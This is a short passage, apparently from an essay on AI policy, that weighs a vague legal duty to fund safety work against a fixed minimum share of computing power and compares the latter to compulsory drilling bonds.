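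A regulator could reply that even a vague duty gives regulators grounds to demand an explanation from a developer whose safety team is plainly too small. A fixed minimum, such as 5% of computing power, would be easier to enforce, but it would encourage developers to relabel other work as safety work. It also wouldn't suit every company, since a developer with one narrow product may need less than 5% and one whose models can break into other companies' systems may need far more.

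Like the compulsory drilling bonds, a legal minimum for safety spending would not help the public identify careful developers unless some spent more than the law required. It could still make AI systems safer, and it would stop rivals from undercutting careful developers by spending nothing on safety.
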